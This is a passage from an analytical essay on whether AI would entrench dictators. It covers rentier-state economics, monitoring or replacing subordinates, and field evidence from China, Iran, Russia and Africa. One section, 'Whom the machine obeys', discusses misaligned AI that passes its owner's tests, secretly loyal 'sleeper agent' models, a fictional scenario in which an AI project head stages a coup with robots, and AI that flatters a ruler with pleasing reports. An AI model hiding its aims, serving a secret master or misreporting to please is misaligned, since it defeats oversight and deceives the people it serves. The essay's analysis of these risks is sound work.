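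Olson also thought that a ruler's time horizon matters. A ruler who expects to fall next year has good reason to seize whatever he can now, while one who expects to rule for decades would lose future revenue by ruining his tax base. So if AI made a dictator more secure, he might at first treat his subjects better than an insecure dictator would, because he would expect to collect the returns. This would last only as long as his subjects produced a large share of his revenue. After that, the same long-term outlook would lead him to invest in his data centres instead.

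Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to "rentier states", such as oil states, which live on payments from outside instead of taxing their own people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. This fits what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found about governments with a lot of unearned revenue.

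An AI workforce is only partly like oil. A ruler can sell oil on the world market even if his own people are destitute, but much of what an AI workforce produces would need domestic customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income goes to labour. If machines took the jobs and nobody redistributed the income, many of those customers would no longer have money to spend. A dictator could sell abroad, or direct the machines to build weapons and palaces, but he could not assume that a large AI workforce would bring in money as oil does.

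If private companies own the data centres, the ruler depends on a few firms instead of millions of taxpayers, and the firms' owners would become important members of his coalition. He could nationalise the firms, as many oil states did with foreign oil companies, but he would then have to manage the AI programme himself, which is probably harder to do well than running an oilfield.

The most serious difference between oil and machines is that oil money pays for soldiers and policemen but does not replace them, while machines could. Gulf monarchs have spent much of their income on free health care, subsidised fuel and comfortable public jobs for citizens, surely in part out of generosity, but also to keep the peace. A ruler whose revenue and police force both came from machines would have less need to spend money this way, which would make things worse for the subjects.

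The effect of a windfall also depends on the country's institutions at the time. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, saving the proceeds in a large public fund. A dictatorship has no parliament that could insist on such a fund.

The comparison with oil therefore describes a dictator's incentives fairly well once the economy hardly needs human workers, but poorly before then. While people and AI still work together, a skilled worker with good software may produce far more than he used to, which would give even a selfish ruler more reason to educate and keep him. That period could last for years or decades.

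### Watching subordinates or replacing them

Besides raising revenue, a dictator has to decide whom to trust with it. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that AI offers him two ways to avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence in his subordinates. The first is monitoring, which means using AI to watch them closely enough to deter shirking and plotting, and the second is substitution, which means giving their work to machines.

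Monitoring could change whom a ruler appoints. Suppose an able general is worth 10 to him and a mediocre one is worth 4. The able general has a 5% chance of staging a successful coup, which would be a loss of 200 to the ruler, while the mediocre one has no chance. The expected loss from a coup is 10, more than the 6 he would gain from the better general, so he appoints the mediocre one. If AI catches three out of four plots in time, the expected loss falls to 2.5, and he appoints the able general instead. Monitoring therefore makes an able general less dangerous to him and gives him a better army, which might add to his external power too.

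AI might detect, for example, that a governor has started to spend more than he earns or to meet different people. Dictators traditionally learn such things from informers, whose reports may be biased by their own friendships and grudges. But a clever general who knows about the system will avoid it, for example by leaving his phone at home and talking to his friends on a hunting trip. The plots that monitoring misses will tend to be those of the most capable plotters, so the 2.5 in the example is probably too low.

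Monitoring also affects officials who have no wish to seize power. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) regards civil servants who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy, and she expects autocrats with AI surveillance to find and remove them. In an established dictatorship, removing them would increase domestic control because the remaining officials would carry out orders as given. The ruler might regret some of these removals, since an official who quietly ignores an impossible grain quota may prevent a famine.

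Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if somebody succeeds in controlling them, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or object on principle, as human helpers can. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran on to the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. The computer-generated presenters now in use at the state network RT cannot protest like this. Controllable AI would appeal to a ruler who distrusts his officers. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* treats Xi Jinping's purge of his top generals and his army's adoption of AI as responses to the same distrust.

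Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that either method would free the ruler from other people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work himself. The engineers choose which threats the system flags and how the results appear on the ruler's screen. They could delay a warning by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail on the day a rival moves against the ruler. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who came to decide who would be emperor. Nero lost his throne when the guard deserted him.

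Governments already treat technical specialists with care. After many Russian IT specialists left the country in 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed exemptions from conscription, tax relief for their firms and subsidised mortgages. It could not know which of them it would need most, so it had to be generous to a large group. A dictator without his own AI industry would have to rent systems from foreign companies and depend on their engineers instead.

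The comparison with the Praetorians, who had swords and stood next to the emperor, exaggerates the danger in one respect. Engineers have neither troops nor a popular following, so they would find it hard to take power for themselves. They are more dangerous as accomplices, because a general with a few loyal battalions might succeed in a coup if engineers disabled the warning systems for a single night. The ruler could employ two rival teams to inspect each other's work, much as dictators set their security services against one another. But if the teams disagreed about some lines of code, he would have to decide between them without knowing anything about code.

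### What if AI maintains the AI?

The objection about engineers would be much weaker if AI could do their work. AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, and Amodei points out that four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. A ruler planning ten years ahead should therefore not expect to need the same engineers for long.

But an AI that writes code for human engineers is still far from a system that maintains itself. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that would take an engineer a few hours. If a job consists of ten such tasks, all of which must succeed, and nobody corrects the failures, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of completing it (0.5 to the power of ten). With a 95% success rate on each task, the chance would be about 60%. Agents can notice some of their own mistakes and try again, which would raise both figures. But keeping a national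 security system running for years while hostile states try to break into it is harder than completing separate tasks, and a dictator whose models lag behind the best would start with a lower success rate.

The ruler's dependence on his helpers might grow before it disappears. A department of 500 engineers is large enough for some to check the others, and the ruler can dismiss any one of them. If AI takes over nearly all the work and leaves five specialists who understand the rest, those five would be very hard to replace and could easily agree to act together. In terms of the earlier calculation, he would have a much smaller coalition with a much higher price.

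If AI eventually does all of the work, the ruler can dismiss the five specialists too. He would then have nobody to bribe, watch or fear. He would also have only the system's own reports to show him whether it was working as he intended.

### Whom the machine obeys

Everything in the most favourable row of the table depends on machines that obey only the ruler, which a misaligned AI would not do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that people might stage a coup with a misaligned system that hides its real aims. The coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. They think this is less likely with an obviously misaligned system, because nobody would want to rely on it. The greatest danger to a dictator is therefore a misaligned system that passes his tests.

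The AI might also be secretly loyal to whoever built it. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. Such deception is easy to discover now, and hiding it in a major system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects this to change once AI does most AI research, because the head of a project could then order the work without involving another person.

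One of its scenarios follows Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a government superintelligence project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and tells them to make each new generation of AI secretly loyal to him too. No outside body can detect this loyalty, because his project has the most capable AI and inspectors have to use weaker systems. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communications equipment that this AI helped to design. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

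A dictator's own head of AI could do the same to him. The dictator would then face the loyalty-competence trade-off again, in the post where incompetence would do the most harm. A mediocre loyalist might build systems that failed in a war or that foreigners could hack, but a brilliant engineer might build excellent systems and keep control of them.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator could adopt the first measure, and would apply the second to everyone but himself. With several systems, a traitor would have to corrupt more than one. But this would protect the dictator less if all the suppliers used the same model to write their code, since every product could contain the same hidden instruction. A ruler who insisted on truly separate systems would have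 to pay for several AI programmes and employ several teams of engineers.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could gain control of the dictator who adopts it. No democratic revolution ever overthrew a Roman emperor, he says, but generals, governors and relatives killed, deposed or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat who adopts AI takes on a subordinate far more capable than he is, which he has no chance of controlling. Because so much power rests with one person, whoever controls that person controls the state. Harari thinks suspicious rulers are especially easy to manipulate, since a clever adviser can choose which enemies they hear about. He advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI.

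The people in Harari's examples all had aims of their own. A Roman general wanted the throne, and an emperor's wife might want it for her son. An AI with no aims beyond its instructions would have no reason to take control of anyone. But it could still mislead the ruler, as Putkaradze's frightened advisers do, if its training rewarded answers that pleased him. He would praise reports of loyal provinces and good harvests, and over time the system would produce more of them.

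Harari also doubts that AI would fix centralised government. Some people now argue that AI could process all the information that reaches a central government, which Soviet planners in Moscow could not do. Harari replies that AI makes mistakes too, and that a dictatorship has no courts, free press or elections to correct a serious one. This objection is weaker against a superintelligence, which would make fewer mistakes, but even a superintelligence could not correct a ruler who rejected its advice.

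A dictator could still have good reason to use the machines, since they only need to be more reliable than his colonels. In the illustration based on Svolik's proportions, a fairly secure ruler faced a yearly coup risk of about 4%. If there were a 1% chance each year that his AI would turn against him, he would be safer with the machines than with the officers. But nobody can estimate that chance. Also, when a colonel rebels, other units may stay loyal, and many coups collapse for that reason. If every drone and police robot ran on the same model, they could all change sides at once.

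### Force still needs hands

A ruler who has not yet built such machines still needs people to suppress dissent. Jie Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that suppression still relies on coercion, and the regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. He expects the costs for autocrats to rise in unexpected ways.

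Better surveillance could even make a ruler more dependent on his police. For example, a force that can arrest 1,000 people a day can handle 800 names a day from informers. If AI supplies 10,000 names a day, nine out of ten known opponents stay free, and the police know it. The ruler can recruit ten times as many policemen, but then he has to pay and trust them, and his coalition grows when AI was supposed to shrink it. A wider crackdown also reaches more of the policemen's own friends and relatives, which makes them more likely to refuse to carry it out.

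The ruler can manage with fewer police by punishing a few hundred people harshly to deter the rest. He can also use penalties that need no police, such as freezing a bank account, cancelling a train ticket or dismissing someone from a state job. Kotkin's point about control over people's life chances applies here, because software could impose such penalties on thousands of people within minutes. So Lian's argument is strongest in emergencies and weaker in ordinary times, when most opponents of a regime act alone and have a good deal to lose.

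These penalties are much less effective against a crowd that has already formed. People who have decided to risk being shot will not go home just because their bank cards have stopped working. Ceaușescu could see without surveillance that the crowd in Bucharest had turned against him, but he needed soldiers who would keep using force.

Forethought assumes robots that can replace a dictator's soldiers, while Lian assumes that the regime still relies on people, so they disagree more about hardware than about politics. With AI that runs only in data centres, a dictator could find most of his opponents and make their lives miserable, but he would still need armed men to clear protesters from a square.

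## Field studies: what AI has done for regimes so far

Governments already use AI to recognise faces, filter posts and search records. These systems are far weaker than a superintelligence, but researchers can measure what they have done for regimes. The best evidence comes from China, where local police forces bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used those differences to test whether the technology reduced unrest and whether police orders made Chinese AI firms more inventive. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The economists then searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts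 from 2013 to 2019 for those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

Police forces tended to buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. AI was already replacing, on a small scale, some of the people a ruler depends on.

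This pattern makes the effect of AI hard to measure. If the police buy the most AI where unrest is worst, a simple comparison will make AI seem to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On some days there is unrest in several parts of China at once, and local weather such as thunder, rain and poor visibility helps determine whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted this. Neither the police nor the protesters control the weather, so the economists could test whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

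The core of their model is

U = b·W − c·W·A + other terms

U is the amount of unrest, W is the amount predicted from the weather, and A is the amount of AI that the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. In the basic version, b is 0.92 and c is 0.23. When police have an average amount of AI, a rise of one in W raises unrest by 0.92. When they have one standard deviation more AI than average, the same rise in W raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. One standard deviation more of AI and cameras together cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because nobody can search that much footage by hand.

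The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The estimate with the most controls is a 28% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 54%. Facial recognition may have prevented anywhere from almost none to about half of the unrest that good protesting weather would otherwise have brought.

Unlike the weather, the amount of police AI in a prefecture is not random. Prefectures with a lot of it might also have better governments or more ambitious officials, and these might explain the calm. The economists tested several such explanations. AI bought by agencies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect on unrest. A place's past unrest and its leaders' chances of promotion made no difference either. These checks make the result more believable, although a police force that is good at buying AI may also be good at other things that nobody measured.

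Even if the estimate is right, it measures local unrest, not the regime's survival. None of these episodes came close to bringing down the Communist Party. In the earlier illustration, a fairly secure ruler faced a 6% risk of losing power each year, including 0.63 percentage points from popular uprisings. If facial recognition cut that part by a quarter, his expected tenure would rise by about five months. The gain could be larger, because a local protest that police stop early cannot grow into a national one. It could also be smaller, because a system that finds ten strike organisers may be of little use against a crowd of 100,000.

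The study also covers only China, which had a large, well-organised police force before it bought any AI, and the data end in 2020. Facial recognition at that time could match a face to a name, but it could not read a suspect's messages and work out whom he was likely to recruit, which a current language model could try to do. The economists do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

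### Does surveillance pay for better AI?

The police contracts also seem to have helped the firms. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were commercial, like a recognition system for shops. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

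A police contract brings in money, but it can also give a firm access to huge quantities of video and photographs of faces. The firm can train its software on them and use what it learns in products for other customers. This may be why firms with police contracts gained more than firms that won contracts from other agencies in the same restless places. The economists found no sign that rival AI firms suffered. But they counted products, most of which they acknowledge were small improvements rather than major inventions.

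A regime that buys AI to control unrest might also be funding better AI, which it could use to control unrest more effectively. Many economists expect dictatorships to fall behind in technology, because entrepreneurs who fear that the state will seize their companies have less reason to build them. If repression instead supports innovation, a dictator could keep control at home without giving up as much power abroad.

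The loop does not always sustain itself. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a regime that invests in digital surveillance to keep political control. In the model, even a deeply autocratic regime can have fast-growing AI if it is good at extracting useful data from what its people do. If it is bad at this, harsher rule goes together with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare.

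A small difference can have a large effect. Suppose, to use invented figures, that surveillance data improve a country's AI by 8% a year, while repression sets it back by 5% because engineers emigrate and investors stay away. The AI then improves by 3% a year and doubles in about 24 years. If the two rates are swapped, it loses half its value in about 23 years. Gomes's results come from numerical simulations, so they show that both outcomes are possible, but not which one China or any other country is heading for.

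Beraja and his co-authors compare the Chinese loop with aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemistry in imperial Germany, where autocratic governments also supported technology that strengthened them. Each country became a world leader in its field, but both regimes still fell. The German regime fell after defeat in war, and the Soviet regime fell after economic decline and a split among its leaders, problems that better rockets could have done little to solve.

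### Digital repression across countries

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright directly tested how digital repression relates to regime survival in the world's autocracies from 2001 to 2017. They measured repression with an index that combined experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing foreign platforms with state-controlled ones.

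When a regime increased its digital repression by one unit (slightly more than a standard deviation), its chance of facing any protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest reduction given the average chance of 58%. The number of protests also fell.

The results for survival depend on whether regimes are compared with each other or with themselves over time. Regimes with one unit more digital repression than others were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year. The average risk was 3.7%, so this is a reduction of about a third. If it were entirely due to digital repression, it would raise a typical regime's expected life from 27 years to about 42. But when the researchers looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect of digital repression was close to zero and not statistically significant.

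The second comparison is better at separating cause from coincidence. China's government has a large party, a big budget and a long history of surveillance, so it would probably be harder to overthrow than the government of a poor and divided country even if neither had the internet. Comparing the two regimes mixes the effects of these advantages with the effect of digital repression, while comparing China with itself a few years earlier holds many of them constant. However, only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect. The difference between regimes is also no longer statistically significant under some other standard methods.

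The index measures much more than AI. North Korea has the highest score, and Eritrea and Tajikistan score much higher than their technical ability would suggest, because any government that controls the cables can shut down the internet. Researchers could repeat the test with a newer dataset, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, which runs to 2024 and includes the years in which facial recognition spread.

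Frantz and colleagues also found that physical violence, including torture and political killings, increased along with digital repression. This fits the argument that surveillance identifies opponents but people still have to arrest them. In Egypt, the government put software on dissidents' phones that revealed their messages, contacts and location, and the security services then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. On this evidence, better information does not make a regime less violent, though it may let the regime punish fewer bystanders.

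Most of this research is about protesters, although insiders have removed far more dictators. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) is an exception. It found that across 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014, rulers whose governments spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in office. Yoo and Moon suggest that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and silence rivals or deter them from organising. But a ruler who is secure for other reasons may also find it easier to run a propaganda operation, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Chinese weather study. The study also covers a period when people had to write most disinformation themselves, which AI can now do almost for free.

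#### What happens when a regime buys the technology abroad

Most dictators do not have an industry like China's, so they import surveillance technology. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, worth about $1.6 billion in total, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The study used data from countries without such projects to predict how much digital repression each recipient would have had without the projects. Surveillance, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and punishment for online posts all rose above the prediction in autocracies, but none did in democracies.

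The same equipment therefore seems to have different effects under different governments. A network that lets the police inspect internet traffic is less useful for repression if a court can forbid the inspection or a newspaper can expose it. But the study measures repression, so it shows that these governments repressed their people more, not whether they lasted longer.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals for AI surveillance systems between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Mature democracies bought more systems on average than other countries. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China, especially in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time.

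In a commentary on interest.co.nz, three of the economists say they think a government in trouble uses several tools at once, buying cameras and weakening elections for the same reason. They therefore reject the conclusion that Chinese cameras damaged those institutions. But they also report suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

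Imported AI may help new autocrats more than old ones. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added cameras. A government without these networks can now buy part of the system ready-made. This is plausible, but the purchase doesn't include the committees. A camera can show that a man attended an illegal meeting, while a neighbour on the committee can also talk to his mother about it and report what he said there.

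### China's health codes and the White Paper protests

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China controlled people's movement with a green, yellow or red code on each person's phone. Someone with a red code might be unable to board a train or enter a shop. In 2022, after several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, depositors planned to travel there to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red, although the codes were supposed to show only infection risk.

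This let a few officials immobilise people in distant cities with hardly any police and no arrests. But it worked for only a few weeks. News of the tactic spread, Zhengzhou punished five officials for it, and in July a large crowd of depositors gathered there anyway. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, and the authorities then announced they would begin repaying smaller depositors.

The codes also depended on people accepting them as a health measure. Once officials had used them against bank customers, anyone with a red code had reason to wonder whether he was infected or officials just wanted to restrict his movements. By November 2022, anger at the pandemic restrictions had grown into protests in many cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for, and the protests became known as the White Paper protests. Some protesters criticised the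 central leadership directly.

On 7 December, the government lifted many of the restrictions. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters. AI had failed to prevent a national movement in the world's most closely watched large country. The movement probably hastened a change in an important policy, although economic strain was pushing the government in the same direction. But the regime never lost control of its forces, and it could identify participants afterwards. Xi Jinping stayed in office and was rid of an unpopular policy, so the outcome was a success as measured by tenure.

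Anastasopoulos and Lian see a general pattern here, which they call threshold whiplash. An automated system needs a cutoff for what counts as dangerous. Partly because real threats are rare, a strict cutoff flags many innocent people, but a loose one misses more real threats. The government tightens the cutoff when it is nervous, angers too many innocent people, and then suddenly loosens it. The pandemic fits this pattern, but its lockdowns affected hundreds of millions of people at once. A regime that used similar tools against only a few thousand known activists would anger far fewer people.

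The treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the main example of much tighter control. The authorities combined biometric records, phone tracking and AI-generated risk scores to monitor an entire population. They also deployed a very large police force and carried out mass detentions, so it is hard to know how much of the control came from AI. The case does show that a regime with enough police can act on the information these systems produce, at least against a minority in one region.

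The China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests elsewhere in China, which Carrozza and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt the power of digital control. Deleting posts does not resolve the unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water that people protest about. The trend is still compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. If hardship would have doubled the number of protests and surveillance limited the rise to 50%, surveillance would have prevented a quarter of the protests that would otherwise have occurred. Better recording could also account for part of the increase.

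### Iran: a camera system and a massacre

After the 2022 protests over the compulsory headscarf, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. The cameras did not deter the protesters or enable the government to stop them.

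The Iranian government stopped the protests by shooting protesters. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), security forces received orders to shoot to kill on the evening of 8 January, and eyewitnesses described snipers and heavy machine guns. The Basij militia and the Revolutionary Guards did most of the killing over the next two days.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The government reported 3,117 deaths. Activists who had been accurate in earlier unrest counted at least 6,126, according to TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026), an Associated Press report, but the agency could not check the count. Three days later, the Center for Human Rights in Iran reported 6,479 confirmed deaths and another 17,091 under review. In February, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, *1 month after Iran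 regime's deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts*, gave a toll of more than 6,400 protesters killed, with over 11,000 further deaths under review. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. The activists' confirmed count is about twice the official one, and the highest estimates remain unproven.

Iran is strong evidence that surveillance did not remove the ruler's dependence on armed men. The regime survived the uprising because enough of its men kept using force. Ceaușescu fell when his soldiers stopped, and the Iranian government might also have fallen, despite its cameras, if many of its men had refused.

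Digital tools probably helped more with the aftermath and with hiding what had happened. The authorities cut off the internet, which kept most of the evidence from smaller cities out of sight. Security forces watched hospitals for wounded protesters, and arrests passed 51,500. But turning off the network in a crisis also deprives a government of much of its surveillance, including what the security services could have learned from people's messages. Carter and Carter note that shutdowns reduce the quality of a government's intelligence.

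### Russia and Africa

Cameras are much more effective against one person than against a million. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police identified him using the city's facial-recognition system and arrested him, and a court fined him for an unauthorised solo demonstration. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had by then left the court's jurisdiction, so the judgment did not restrain the Russian police.

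Such prosecutions show how the technology can help a ruler between crises. A lone protester could once hope to disappear into the crowd, but now he must expect a visit from the police. This could discourage the first person in Kuran's chain of ten, who protests no matter what, or take him off the street before the second person sees him. This benefit would be hard to detect in protest statistics, which don't record demonstrations that never start.

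Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance systems, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network that Khalid Bencherif describes in Global Voices. Nigeria accounted for over $470 million of that. Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment.

The governments usually say they need the cameras to fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that crime fell. According to Bencherif, the cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and people have protested. He argues that the cameras rarely need to lead to an arrest, because people who believe they are being watched stay at home.

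The $2 billion figure doesn't show how much the governments gained from what they bought. Some of these systems may work badly, and a police force that can't pay for fuel will not catch many people with facial recognition. But a camera that doesn't work can still frighten people who think it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They argue that the fear fades once people see the system fail, as it did in Henan and Tehran. If so, a dictator gets more from a weak system while it is new, and he has reason to hide its mistakes.

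### AI inside the government

The systems described so far monitor ordinary people, but China has also tried AI on its own officials, who are closer to the group that usually removes dictators. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 on an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared many government databases. It could detect, for example, that an official's relatives had acquired property his salary could not explain. The system flagged more than 8,700 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

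Zero Trust apparently worked well enough to alarm the officials it monitored. They resisted it, and several local governments switched it off. By the time of the report, it was running in only about 30 counties and cities, around 1% of the country. Monitoring was supposed to make a ruler less dependent on his subordinates, but this system depended on them, because they controlled its databases and could shut it down.

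The central leadership could presumably have forced local officials to keep Zero Trust, but it may not have wanted to. Corruption is one of the private rewards that keep members of a winning coalition loyal, and a system that caught every bribe would take that reward away. A ruler may prefer to know about the bribes and punish only the officials he distrusts. A secret system that reported only to him would be more useful for that than Zero Trust, and harder for local officials to switch off.

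Zero Trust looked for corruption, which leaves traces in land registers and bank accounts. Its record is weak evidence of how well AI could prevent a coup, because a conspiracy between two generals may leave no traces.

RT's computer-generated presenters are a small example of substitution. They replace a few people who could embarrass the government on air, but editors and technicians still decide what they say, and Ovsyannikova was an editor. Presenters could never have overthrown Vladimir Putin, so replacing them does almost nothing to keep him in power.

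In 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is still a target, so it is too early to treat it as evidence that an autocracy can rely on AI to run its government.

The plan's effect on the rulers' power will depend on which half of the government's work they hand over. Agents that renew licences and process visas could save a great deal of money, but they would do little to change who can threaten the ruling families, because the clerks who do this work don't command troops. Agents that chose which officers to promote, moved money between ministries or gave orders to the police would matter much more. It would also matter whether officials could still overrule the agents, and who could change their instructions.

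## Experiments and tests: detecting dissent, changing minds and obeying orders

Field studies can only measure AI that governments have already bought, much of which is several years old. Experiments can test newer systems and isolate one ability at a time, although the conditions are artificial and the stakes are usually small. Researchers have tested three abilities that a dictator would want: finding his opponents, changing people's minds, and carrying out orders that a person might refuse.

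### Finding ten people in a million

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If a ruler moves the cutoff of a system for detecting threats so that it flags fewer innocent people (false positives), it misses more real threats (false negatives), and vice versa. The tightening and loosening of China's pandemic controls is one result of this dilemma.

They argue that better AI will not free him from this choice, mainly because real threats are so rare. Suppose a city of one million people contains ten real threats, and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 real threats and about 10,000 harmless people (1% of the other 999,990), so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic. The police can pursue everyone on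 the list and make thousands of new enemies, or ignore a system that the government has paid for.

They are right about a single test with a fixed error rate. But a doctor who screens healthy people for a rare disease has the same problem, and she orders a second test before operating. Suppose the ruler's system runs a second check that is also 99% accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. Of the 10,000 innocent people who failed the first check, about 100 would fail the second, and a third such check would leave about one.

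| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Each check removes 99% of the innocent people still on the list but only 1% of the real threats. After k checks, the list contains 999,990 × 0.01^k innocent people and 10 × 0.99^k real threats.

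Anastasopoulos and Lian do consider follow-up, but they assume humans would do it and expect a backlog of alerts. If an officer needs a day for each name, 10,000 names would occupy about 45 officers for a year. A country of 100 million people would need about 4,500. A superintelligent AI might read a suspect's messages, bank records and travel history in minutes. Processing power could therefore change the result after all, by letting the state examine more evidence about each person.

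Cheap follow-up checks would also let the ruler set the first cutoff low enough to flag a tenth of the city, and so catch some threats that a stricter cutoff would miss. The first list would contain 100,000 innocent people, but two more independent checks would reduce that number to ten.

The rarity of threats also matters much less among the insiders who most often overthrow dictators. Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 senior officers are plotting. A single check with 99% accuracy would flag about ten plotters and ten loyal officers, so about half of the alarms would be true, and the ruler could have people investigate all twenty officers. But the system would have few past plots to learn from, and arresting ten loyal officers might provoke a coup.

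### When the checks share a mistake

These calculations assume that the checks make independent mistakes, and in politics they often won't. Some innocent people look suspicious for a lasting reason. A defence lawyer talks to dissidents every week, and so does a dissident's sister. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent people on the first list are like this, and that every check relies on their contacts. All 2,000 will still be on the list after three checks, about 200 for each real threat. More checks of the same sort would not help, so the AI would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the lawyer and her clients said to each other.

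Missed threats are harder to correct, because later checks only take names off the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people under surveillance adapt by inventing slang, changing their routes and moving to private conversations. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Plotters who know which signs the system is designed to detect will avoid them. A conspirator who has learned to look ordinary may pass the third check for the same reason as the first.

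People sometimes evade surveillance without trying. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China, recalled that on a visit there, most of the women she saw wore sun masks that hid nearly the whole face. She put this down mostly to vanity, but the masks also defeat facial recognition, and so many people wear them that a mask does not mark anyone out as a dissident.

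Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that officials told to deliver stability have a reason to suppress alerts, while those told to be vigilant have a reason to inflate them. If a policeman invents a suspicious meeting to meet his quota, three AI checks that all rely on his report will make the same mistake. An AI could compare the report with phone records and camera footage, which would be harder for the policeman to fake. How well it could detect such falsehoods would depend on how many separate sources the state had, as well as on how well the AI reasoned.

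A ruler may also accept a lot of errors. Pan argues that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives, and that the public turns against surveillance only when it disrupts the lives of a large share of people, as the pandemic lockdowns did. One per cent of China's population is about 14 million people. The regime could probably bear 14 million false alarms if the penalty were a visit from the police, but 14 million wrongful prison sentences would be much harder to bear. Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, who took part in the same interview, added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less of a backlash and so become stronger.

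### How censorship weakens the censor's AI

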